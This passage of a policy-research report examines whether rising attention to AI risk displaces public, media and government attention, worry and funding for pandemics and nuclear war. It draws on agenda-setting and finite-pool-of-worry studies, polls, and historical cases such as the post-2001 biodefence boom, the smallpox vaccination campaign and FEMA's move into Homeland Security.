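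A new issue could therefore badly harm an old one in a short time, even if it took little from it on average over a decade. A committee that drops its arms control work for a year may miss the year in which a treaty is up for renewal. Camargo and colleagues suggest that the dominance of terrorism after September 11, 2001 may explain a lack of resources for public health. They don't test this, however, and the anthrax letters that autumn brought biodefence a great deal of money.

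### How one issue can help another

John Kingdon, another American political scientist, gave a more hopeful account of short bursts of attention. He argued in the 1980s that governments act when three things coincide: officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood favours action. He called this moment a *policy window*. Windows close quickly, so advocates prepare their proposals in advance and wait. Kingdon also thought that a window for one subject makes one for a similar subject more likely, because politicians want to repeat a success and advocates can reuse an argument that worked.

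An old issue can also survive by being linked to a new one, which Downs mentions in passing as one way a faded problem returns. Biosecurity specialists had wanted better screening of synthetic DNA orders long before ChatGPT, and President Biden took up the idea in his October 2023 executive order on AI. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed that humans rather than AI should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The old issue does gain attention this way, but mainly for the part that involves the new one. An official worried about AI in nuclear command systems, for example, has no particular reason to care how many warheads those systems control.

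The effect can occur in the news, as in Zhu's recession result, because reporters writing about one problem may explain its consequences for another. Zhu also cites research by James Hertog, John Finnegan and Emily Kahn on news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which coverage of one disease either increased coverage of the others or had no effect on it. Coverage of one catastrophic risk could likewise increase coverage of others if editors treated them as a single subject, so that a reporter hired to cover the risk of extinction from AI also wrote about engineered viruses. This is less likely if the technology desk covers AI and the foreign desk covers nuclear weapons.

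Agendas can also grow. In *The Great Broadening*, Jones, Theriault and Whyman describe how the US federal government expanded from the late 1950s through the 1970s into areas it had previously left to states, local governments and civil society. Committees partly explain this growth. In *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner (1995) note that strict rules decide which committee considers a bill, but committees have much more freedom to hold nonlegislative hearings. Ambitious chairs use those hearings to claim new issues before their rivals do. A dozen committees could therefore hold hearings on AI without displacing other issues.

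It is less clear that extra hearings lead to extra laws. Zhu describes the agenda as a series of filters, each with less capacity than the one before: many interest groups raise issues, the news covers some of them, the public worries about fewer, and governments act on fewer still. Congress can hold parallel hearings on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, but the Senate floor has one schedule, and the staff who negotiate a major bill can't negotiate three at once. Competition should therefore be strongest near the end of the process, where researchers have fewer events to count.

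The growth of specialist media has had a similarly limited effect. Maratea found that blogs gave campaigners almost unlimited space for their claims, but nearly 90 percent of blogs in the mid-2000s got fewer than 100 visits a day, and readers and journalists concentrated on a few famous ones. A newsletter on arms control can now exist alongside a hundred newsletters on AI. It can keep specialists and perhaps a few legislators' aides informed, but it doesn't draw the public's attention to nuclear weapons.

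Meirick and Edy (2019) argue in *Consensus without Focus* that mainstream news may still widen what the public cares about by giving people shared concerns about problems outside their own experience. This matters especially for catastrophic risks, because very few people have experienced nuclear war and nobody has experienced extinction.

### What counts could show about AI

The studies above end too early to show whether attention to pandemics or nuclear weapons fell after attention to AI rose. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) analysed nearly 22,000 congressional committee hearings from 1971 to 2010. Camargo and colleagues chart British opinion up to 2016, and Peng and Zhu's polls end in 2020. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 30, 2022.

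The dates of major events give only a rough idea of the order in which attention to pandemics and AI changed. Public concern about COVID-19 almost certainly fell before attention to AI rose, since by mid-2022 few Americans told Gallup it was the country's most important problem. AI therefore can't have started that decline, though it may have made a revival of interest less likely. Attention to future pandemics may not have followed concern about COVID-19, and could have fallen earlier, later or not at all.

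Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought nuclear threats back into the news, and that October Biden spoke publicly of a risk of "Armageddon". Attention to nuclear war was therefore probably well above normal just before ChatGPT appeared, and it would probably have fallen anyway. A drop in attention to nuclear weapons between 2022 and 2024, alongside a rise in attention to AI, would not by itself show that one had displaced the other.

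Later events, including elections, would confuse the comparison further. The war in Gaza took up foreign news coverage from October 2023. Bird flu appeared in American dairy cattle in early 2024, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The British Parliament did not sit for several weeks around the July 2024 election, so a monthly count of speeches on any subject would have dropped to zero for reasons unrelated to AI.

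A proper test would count news stories, congressional hearings and parliamentary debates on all three subjects every month from about 2015 to 2026. Researchers would need both raw numbers and shares, adjusted for the number of days each legislature sat. Polls would be a poor substitute because so few people name these dangers. If 1 percent of 1,000 respondents name nuclear war, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so it would be hard to detect even a halving from one month to the next.

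Simple keyword searches would also miscount documents. In older public health documents "AI" often means avian influenza, so a search could count a pandemic threat as artificial intelligence. A search for "nuclear" would include documents about power stations. Researchers should count a hearing on both AI and biological weapons in a separate category, because counting it only under AI would make attention to biosecurity appear to fall when it had risen.

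Counting hearings also gives a serious investigation the same weight as a hearing held for show. Lewallen and colleagues found that the quality of information Congress obtains from hearings fell quickly in some policy areas and much less in others. Ten hearings on pandemics in 2025 might therefore be more or less informative than ten in 2015, depending on whom the committees invited and what they asked.

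With good counts, researchers could estimate how much attention pandemics and nuclear weapons would have received without the rise of AI. They could, for example, compare committees that took up AI with similar committees that did not. Suppose hearings on pandemics fell by 30 percent in the committees that took up AI and by 25 percent in the others. AI would then account for at most about 5 percentage points of the decline, and the rest would have some other cause. The comparison could mislead if committees turned to AI because they had already lost interest in pandemics, so researchers would need to check whether pandemic hearings had followed similar trends in both groups before 2022.

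News coverage allows a sharper test over a few days. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and he returned within a week. The dispute received heavy coverage and was unrelated to pandemics or nuclear weapons. If stories about those two risks fell below their usual level that week, and fell more than stories about sport or crime, that would be good evidence of direct competition for news space. It would not show whether the drop lasted or affected legislators.

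## Whether worry about one threat displaces worry about another

People can read less about pandemics than they once did and still fear them just as much. News stories and hearings measure *attention*, the time and thought people give to a danger. *Worry* is how uneasy the danger makes them when they think about it. A man whose daughter is in hospital may not think about his leaking roof all week, but if a neighbour mentions it, he will say it worries him. If AI only draws attention away from pandemics and nuclear war, the public may still support work on them, but some of that support may be lost if AI also makes people worry less about them.

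The best-known argument that people's capacity for worry is limited comes from the psychologist Elke Weber. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she asked why global warming frightened so few people and considered whether scientists should make its consequences more vivid. She warned that this might make people less concerned about other risks, because they seem to have only so much capacity for worry. She cited 1991 research by Linville and Fischer in support of this idea, known as the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis.

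Her main evidence was an experiment that she and two colleagues ran with farmers in Argentina. The farmers faced the same planting decisions in two scenarios and rated their worry about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10. The second scenario added a forecast of a bad growing season. Worry about the climate rose, as expected, but worry about politics fell even though nothing political had changed. In both scenarios, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of about −0.5.

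Those correlations are weak evidence of a limit on worry, because a farmer with good irrigation has reason to fear taxes more than drought. The fall in political worry is better evidence, but the farmers rated all four worries together, and some may have lowered their rating for politics only to show how much the forecast mattered.

### COVID-19 as a natural experiment

COVID-19 provided a much larger test because it frightened people all over the world within weeks, for reasons unrelated to their views on climate change. Researchers were already measuring those views. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. This result counts against the hypothesis,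 whose main proponent, Weber, was one of the researchers.

An early version of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to increase too. As cases rose, attention to both climate change and terrorism fell, while worry about both grew. Attention to unemployment rose along with attention to COVID-19, presumably because people were losing their jobs in the pandemic.

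Sisco and colleagues concluded that worry about one threat spreads to another. Alternatively, people may report more worry about everything in some months, in which case COVID-19 did not specifically increase worry about climate change. Neither explanation fits well with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among threats.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. On three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate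 change is real and that people cause it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

These questions were about beliefs, and somebody can believe that climate change is serious without worrying about it. Evensen and colleagues call for measures closer to emotion. They also point out that Britain had large climate protests and a new net-zero law between the two surveys, which could have raised concern and hidden a fall. They doubt this explanation, partly because very few respondents had taken part in the protests and partly because hearing about them was not associated with any change in how serious people thought the problem was.

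The researchers suggest that climate change has become a permanent worry for many British people, which a new crisis cannot easily displace. If so, the result may apply better to nuclear war, which people have feared since 1945, than to a newer worry such as AI.

Attention to climate change, by contrast, fell sharply. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets from the UK and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent before March 2020 to 0.064 percent afterwards. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5 percent of the total. If they had displaced all other subjects proportionally, the share for "climate" would have fallen only to about 0.143 percent, so climate change lost much more of its share than most subjects did. Some of the fall probably had more to do with lockdowns than with limited attention, since lockdowns stopped climate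 marches and the UN postponed that year's climate summit. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) reports that sharing of climate content on Facebook in the United States fell by 80 percent in spring 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

Studies of war have found similar but less consistent results. Stefkovics (2025), in *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, compared surveys from January and autumn 2022 across the European Union. Fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 countries and fell in none, although it rose slightly less in countries near the fighting. A review article, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, cites other research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts, and calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

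### What tweets and surveys measure

Political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh studied the same pandemic and reached the opposite conclusion. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) describes their analysis of nearly 19 million tweets. The number mentioning climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, even though Twitter had more users by then. These tweets became rarer as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, and this held after the researchers allowed for news coverage, natural disasters and political events.

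Like the other studies, Smirnov and Hsieh's found that attention fell, with fewer climate tweets during surges. The climate tweets that people did write during surges also contained less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh took this as a sign that worry had fallen too, and so as support for the finite pool. A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), applied three standard word lists to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022 and again found less fear and anxiety during surges. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

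The emotional tone of tweets about a subject can change even when nobody's feelings do, because different people tweet about it on different days. Suppose that 100 people tweet about climate change on an ordinary day and 50 of them sound afraid. During a COVID-19 surge, 30 of the fearful ones tweet about hospitals instead. The fearful share of climate tweets falls from 50 percent to 29 percent, although everyone is as afraid of climate change as before. Surveying the same people repeatedly avoids this problem.

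Surveys have the opposite weakness. Asking about climate change makes respondents think about it, so they may report a worry they had not thought about for weeks. People could therefore have a finite pool of worry in daily life that doesn't show up in their survey answers.

Whether surveys or tweets are the better measure depends on the use. If a government proposed to cut its pandemic programme and the news covered it, surveys would be the better guide to how people would react, because the coverage would remind them of the danger just as a survey question does. Tweets would be the better guide if nobody reported the cut, and they suggest that few people would bring it up.

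### The dispute over AI's present harms

In AI, most of the argument about distraction has concerned the technology's present harms, such as biased decisions, job losses and deepfakes. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", compared warnings of extinction to a magician's "sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues (quoted in Price). It also said that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies, because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

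Other critics were more specific about what the warnings displaced. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, said that a "ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first diverts resources and legislative attention. A House of Lords committee later said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although it did not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?*.

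Price replies to *Nature* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously, so anyone who wants to set extinction aside must be very sure it won't happen. This is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether discussing it draws attention away from other threats.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the part of the argument about individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so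 that they would differ in content but not style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

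| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
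| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, and six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also rose. The exception was in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level. The drop did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category. Participants in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

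This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. The experiments don't show much about the effect of months of such headlines, because participants read five and answered straight away. Participants also rated each kind of harm on its own scale, so they could give every harm the highest rating. They didn't have to make the choice that worried Buolamwini, which is which harm a legislature should deal with first. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

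In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for effects on institutions. He examined what happened to policy, internet searches, social media followings and funding after warnings of extinction became prominent that spring. On policy, he noted that President Biden's executive order in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to extinction. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that worry about extinction was crowding out other concerns, but thought that an international summit had good reason to focus on global dangers.

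Grunewald also modelled Google searches from January 2022 onwards, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright were 0.3 standard deviations lower and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League were 0.3 higher. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates rely on the assumption that no hidden factor moved both kinds of search, which is unlikely to hold in a year with so much AI news, and Grunewald called the evidence weak.

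Funding for groups that work on AI's present harms did not suddenly collapse amid talk of AI causing human extinction. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, roughly four times as much per year. It also increased its yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute. On November 1, 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Funding might still have grown faster without the talk of extinction, because ChatGPT had made every AI problem more prominent. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so an effect might not have appeared by late 2023.

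There could still be slower effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Neither Hoes and Gilardi's ratings nor Grunewald's few months of data could show such an effect.

### AI, pandemics and nuclear war in the same poll

None of these studies measured whether warnings about AI change people's concern about pandemics or nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi came closest, since they also asked participants how important other societal issues were, but they didn't report the answers in their article. Researchers could cheaply repeat the experiment with questions about all three dangers and ask participants to divide a budget among them.

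In January 2022, YouGov asked people in Britain for the most likely causes of human extinction, and 43 percent named nuclear war, 42 percent climate change and 30 percent a pandemic. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the figure for nuclear war rose to 61 percent and the others hardly moved. This suggests that worry about one catastrophe can grow without displacing worry about another, but the evidence is indirect because the question was about likelihood, not worry.

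Polls that include AI mostly put it well behind nuclear weapons and pandemics. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century. Nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction appeared on 42 percent of lists, pandemics on 37 percent and AI on 9 percent. In an American poll, YouGov found 66 percent at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and 53 percent about a pandemic doing so, while AI ranked fifth of nine dangers. More than two years after ChatGPT's release, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 55 percent still chose nuclear war and 26 percent a pandemic. The two American polls asked different questions, so the lower figures in 2025 don't show a decline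 in concern.

Chapman University repeats many of its survey questions from year to year, which makes changes easier to see. The table shows the percentage of Americans who were afraid or very afraid of each thing in *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) and *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

| Fear | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Being unemployed | 30.1 | 44.6 |
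| AI replacing people at work | 46.8 | 49.2 |
| Biological warfare | 52.5 | 52.3 |
| Russia using nuclear weapons | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| North Korea using nuclear weapons | 55.0 | 49.8 |

Fear of unemployment rose by almost half while fear of biological warfare did not change, which is hard to explain if people can hold only a small, fixed amount of fear. The drop in fear of North Korea is larger, but it probably has little to do with AI, because if AI had caused it, fear of biological warfare would have fallen too. Fear of losing work to AI is also a poor proxy for fear of an AI catastrophe, and two years of data can't establish a trend.

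### Why steady worry may not protect a budget

Many people worry about a danger without wanting their government to put it first. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not list AI, so about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction listed it. They were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority.

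People across 33 markets widely regard public health risks as serious, but fewer place them among the most urgent problems, according to GlobeScan's *Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty Emerge as the Public's Most Urgent Global Threats* (2026). In an international survey by The Elders, a group of former political leaders, 71 percent saw pandemics as a significant threat, and 68 percent believed that the lessons of COVID-19 had prepared the world for the next one. Someone who holds both beliefs can worry about pandemics and still see no need to spend more on preparing for them.

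A danger can also fall in people's ranking of concerns when their fear of it has not fallen. Stefkovics found that fear of climate change rose in most of Europe in 2022. Yet Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* describes a survey of 40,000 people in which only 31 percent put climate change among their top three concerns, compared with 52 percent for war. In the countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2025, the gap between climate change and the leading concern grew from 12 points to 16.

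Politicians have more reason to respond to how people rank issues than to how much they worry about each one, because the ranking better predicts how people will vote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigns have changed policy by making an issue more prominent in people's minds, citing civil rights, climate change and gun rights. Legislatures and newsrooms have limited room for such issues, so a pandemic programme could lose money because people had stopped talking about pandemics, even if surveys showed they were as afraid of them as ever. Foundations have even less need to follow public worry, because their trustees don't face voters.

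People who worry about a risk can do too little about it even when no other risk competes for their worry. Weber describes a *single action bias*, in which worried people take one step against a risk, feel better and stop. Radiologists who have found one abnormality on an X-ray often stop looking for others. Among the Argentine farmers, those who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance, although some would have been safer doing all three. A health ministry that has just bought a large vaccine stockpile might neglect disease surveillance for the same reason, rather than because AI spending rose that year.

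## What happened when earlier threats joined the agenda

AI has been a prominent concern for only about four years, too short a time to follow an agency's budget as alarm gives way to neglect. Terrorism and HIV have longer records. Both quickly became priorities in fields where staff were already working on other dangers, and auditors and researchers have since identified some of what that existing work gained and lost.

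### The biodefence boom

In the weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American newsrooms and senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, federal spending on preventing and defending against biological weapons rose from $1.3 billion in the 2001 fiscal year to $5.0 billion in 2002 and $5.6 billion in 2003. The health department's part grew from $324 million to about $4 billion.

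Much of this money paid for things that are useful even without a bioterrorist attack. In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson (2013) put civilian biodefence budgets from 2001 to 2014 at $78.8 billion. Only $13.9 billion went to programmes solely for biodefence, such as anthrax vaccine research. The rest went to programmes with wider goals, such as helping hospitals cope with any sudden rush of patients. The total includes the whole budget of any programme with a major biodefence component, so it probably overstates what the country spent on bioterrorism alone.

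Many microbiologists thought the boom was hurting their field. In March 2005, *Science* published an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, the 758 signatories had all received NIH grants in bacteriology or mycology or helped to award them. They objected that money was going to diseases that hardly any Americans catch. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University scientist who organised the letter, had counted grants before and after the change in policy. The later period was eight months shorter than the earlier one, so the last column of the table adjusts for the difference.

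| Grants for research on | 1996–2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change | Change over equal periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely biological weapons | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Model microbes used in basic research | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

The NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, which had received most of the new research money, published a rebuttal. Its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) points out that Ebright compared unequal periods and looked at only four of the panels that review grant applications. Between 2000 and 2004, the number of panels reviewing work on bacterial physiology grew from 21 to 30. If applications moved to panels outside those four, Ebright would have counted them as lost.

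NIAID's budget figures are more persuasive. The table gives them in millions of dollars, with the rest of the NIH for comparison.

| | 2000 | 2003 | 2005 | Growth, 2000–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIAID, biodefence | 33 | 1,162 | 1,658 | 50-fold |
| NIAID, everything else | 1,744 | 2,445 | 2,646 | 52% |
| Rest of the NIH, without biodefence | 16,027 | 22,558 | 24,082 | 50% |

NIAID's non-biodefence research fell from 98 percent to 61 percent of the institute's budget, but there is no sign that biodefence crowded it out, at least for the institute as a whole. The rest of the NIH works as a rough control group. NIAID's non-biodefence research should have grown more slowly than research elsewhere in the NIH if biodefence had taken money from it, but it grew slightly faster.

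NIAID also says that the Bush administration had already decided to spend this money on biodefence, and that the NIH, the Pentagon and the new Department of Homeland Security were the possible recipients. NIAID was defending its budget, so it had a reason to say this, but the growth figures are consistent with its claim. They can't rule out a broader loss, because growth slowed across the whole NIH after 2003. If security spending contributed to that slowdown, it reduced the control group's growth too.

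A total can also hide a loss in one kind of research. NIAID's other work includes a large HIV programme, which could have grown while basic bacteriology shrank. The institute replies that grants for bacterial physiology rose sharply once the biodefence money arrived. But that count seems to include biodefence grants, so it doesn't answer the complaint that scientists were leaving ordinary bacteria for anthrax. NIAID doesn't deny that some moved, but argues that they were still adding to a common body of knowledge, and that biodefence money also paid for research on drug-resistant tuberculosis and food poisoning. Funding for *Salmonella* research rose by 270 percent between 2000 and 2004.

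The letter was therefore probably wrong that biodefence took money from the rest of NIAID, but it may well have been right that biodefence drew scientists away from basic bacteriology. AI could similarly draw researchers away from other fields without taking those fields' funding. For example, a virologist who wins a grant to test what language models know about viruses has less time to study viruses, even though the grant takes no money from virology.

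### The smallpox campaign

Local health departments had a worse experience. In December 2002, President Bush announced that health workers could volunteer for smallpox vaccination, in case a terrorist or a hostile state had the virus. According to GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), an audit for Congress, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) planned to have about 500,000 people vaccinated within 30 days and up to 10 million more later. After ten weeks, 31,297 people had been vaccinated. The campaign slowed further when some recipients developed heart inflammation, and the total never reached 40,000.

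The CDC's director had estimated the basic cost of giving the vaccine at $13 a person. Local health departments, which also had to plan clinics, train staff, screen volunteers and check on them afterwards, estimated an average of $204. For 500,000 people, the total would be $6.5 million at the first figure and $102 million at the second. The CDC expected departments to pay from the bioterrorism grants they already had, but by March 2003 an average of only 7 percent of that money was still available.

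Departments therefore took staff from other work. Arlington County in Virginia cut back home visits to pregnant women and infants at risk, reduced its school health programmes and left family planning clinics with fewer staff, according to Government Executive's *The Smallpox Shuffle* (2004). In a survey by the national association of local health departments, 79 percent said smallpox work was harming their other preparations for bioterrorism (539 answered that question, according to *Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts*). About 53 percent said smallpox and other bioterrorism work had drawn resources from services such as childhood immunisation.

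The association was asking Washington for more money at the time, and the survey recorded opinions rather than missed appointments. But the first result is hard to dismiss as a general complaint about bioterrorism, because respondents said one bioterrorism programme was damaging others.

This happened even though the CDC awarded state and local agencies $918 million for preparedness in 2002 and $870 million in 2003, by the Institute of Medicine's figures. A health department can't train a nurse in 30 days, so a large grant does little to protect the immunisation clinic if the smallpox clinic needs the same nurse this month. Congress added $100 million for the smallpox campaign, close to what the local estimate implied, but states heard about it only in May 2003. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) cites a local official who told a House committee that the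 money came too late, because her agency had already cut other commitments.

State budget cuts make the losses harder to interpret. CIDRAP's *States' progress in health preparedness called modest* reports that nearly two-thirds of states reduced their public health funds between 2002 and 2003. CBS News, covering the same research, says that Massachusetts and Michigan each cut their own spending by almost a quarter. Some states may have withdrawn money because federal grants had arrived, which would be a form of crowding out. But most states were also in a severe budget crisis, which would have hurt health departments even without a bioterrorism programme. Separating the two explanations would require comparing states with similar deficits but different federal grants.

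Over a slightly longer period, the same departments gained. CDC's *Terrorism Preparedness in State Health Departments* reports, from two surveys of all 50 states, that epidemiology staff working on infectious disease and terrorism rose from 366 in 2001 to 848 in 2003. More than half the states had trouble hiring qualified people, so some of the new staff may have needed considerable training. For *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?*, Staiti, Katz and Hoadley (2003) visited 12 communities and found stronger health departments and better coordination, alongside "modest" drawbacks such as diverted staff. They grew more concerned about the smallpox campaign as the visits went on.

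Even that campaign had some benefits. When monkeypox appeared in the Midwest in the spring of 2003, every affected state had smallpox vaccine, which also protects against monkeypox, and staff who knew how to give it. Health officials also said that the campaign had improved their response to SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread from China that year. But the Institute of Medicine found little evidence to measure either benefit, and the CDC didn't hear about the monkeypox outbreak for 13 days.

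An AI equivalent would be a government telling its biosecurity team to start testing AI models next month and promising to hire more people next year. The team's biosecurity work would suffer at first, even if the government kept its promise in full.

### What remained of biodefence

Researchers and doctors later used much of what the biodefense boom had paid for against ordinary diseases. NIAID had funded two national and nine regional laboratories for work on dangerous microbes by 2004, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of its first decade of work in that area. Several of these laboratories tested drugs and vaccines against COVID-19 in 2020. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which Congress created in 2006 to develop medicines against attacks and pandemics, began funding antibiotics in 2010. It had awarded $959 million for them by 2019, according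 to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. Companies rarely profit much from new antibiotics, so patients with resistant infections may have gained more from the fear of bioterrorism than from a campaign of their own.

The stockpiles have a more mixed record. The federal government released millions of masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and didn't replace most of them before COVID-19. During the 2022 outbreak of mpox (formerly monkeypox), American clinics used a newer smallpox vaccine that biodefence money had helped to develop. But the government had let millions of doses expire, and clinics ran short that summer.

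Funding for the people who would use these supplies also fell. Sell and Watson found that the president's 2014 budget request for state and local preparedness was 30 percent below the 2002 level, and that the request for hospital preparedness was 46 percent below that programme's original 2006 funding. Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict such a decline. The decline also limits how much funding for a new threat can help prepare for an older one, because a health department that hires epidemiologists with bioterrorism money may lose them when legislators stop worrying about bioterrorism.

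### Hurricanes and homeland security

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had spent the 1990s preparing for hurricanes, floods and earthquakes. In March 2003 it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created in response to September 11. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, the federal response was slow and disorganised, and many disaster specialists blamed FEMA's move into the new department.

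Emergency services received plenty of new money, but most of it came with conditions. A GAO audit published a month before Katrina found that almost three-quarters of the Department of Homeland Security's 2005 grant money for first responders was in programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. Twelve of the department's fifteen planning scenarios were attacks, and the other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic. Yet GAO also found that most of the skills the department wanted first responders to have would be useful in any kind of disaster; a fire service, for example, needs working radios after a flood as well as after a bombing.

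The department moved FEMA's preparedness grants to another office and took part of the agency's budget for shared costs. *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, a 2006 Senate committee report, describes an agency with many unfilled posts. It also describes "Hurricane Pam", a July 2004 exercise in which officials planned for a major storm hitting New Orleans. They had not finished the plans when Katrina arrived, partly because FEMA had trouble finding fairly small sums for follow-up meetings.

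This is good evidence that hurricane planning lost money and staff after the move, but other things also went wrong. The Army Corps of Engineers, not FEMA, had designed the floodwalls that failed. In early 2001, before the government began reorganising around terrorism, the Bush administration decided to end Project Impact, a FEMA programme that helped towns reduce damage from future disasters. In 2004, more than a year after joining the department, FEMA handled four hurricanes in Florida without a comparable collapse. Investigators who begin with a disaster will nearly always find neglected plans, and these investigators had no similar agency outside the department to compare with FEMA.

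The Coast Guard is the closest comparison to FEMA. It joined the same department on the same day, and it rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina. The law that created the department kept the Coast Guard intact and protected its older missions, including search and rescue. FEMA's preparedness work had weaker protection, and Congress returned much of it to the agency in 2006. The comparison is only suggestive because the two agencies differ in many other ways; for example, the Coast Guard owns helicopters. But it suggests that sharing a department with a more prominent threat isn't always harmful.

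The comparison is useful for AI only where a government puts AI and an older danger under one manager or in one grant programme. A combined security directorate could move a pandemic office's travel money to AI, but a separate AI institute with its own budget can't take that money.

### Aid for HIV

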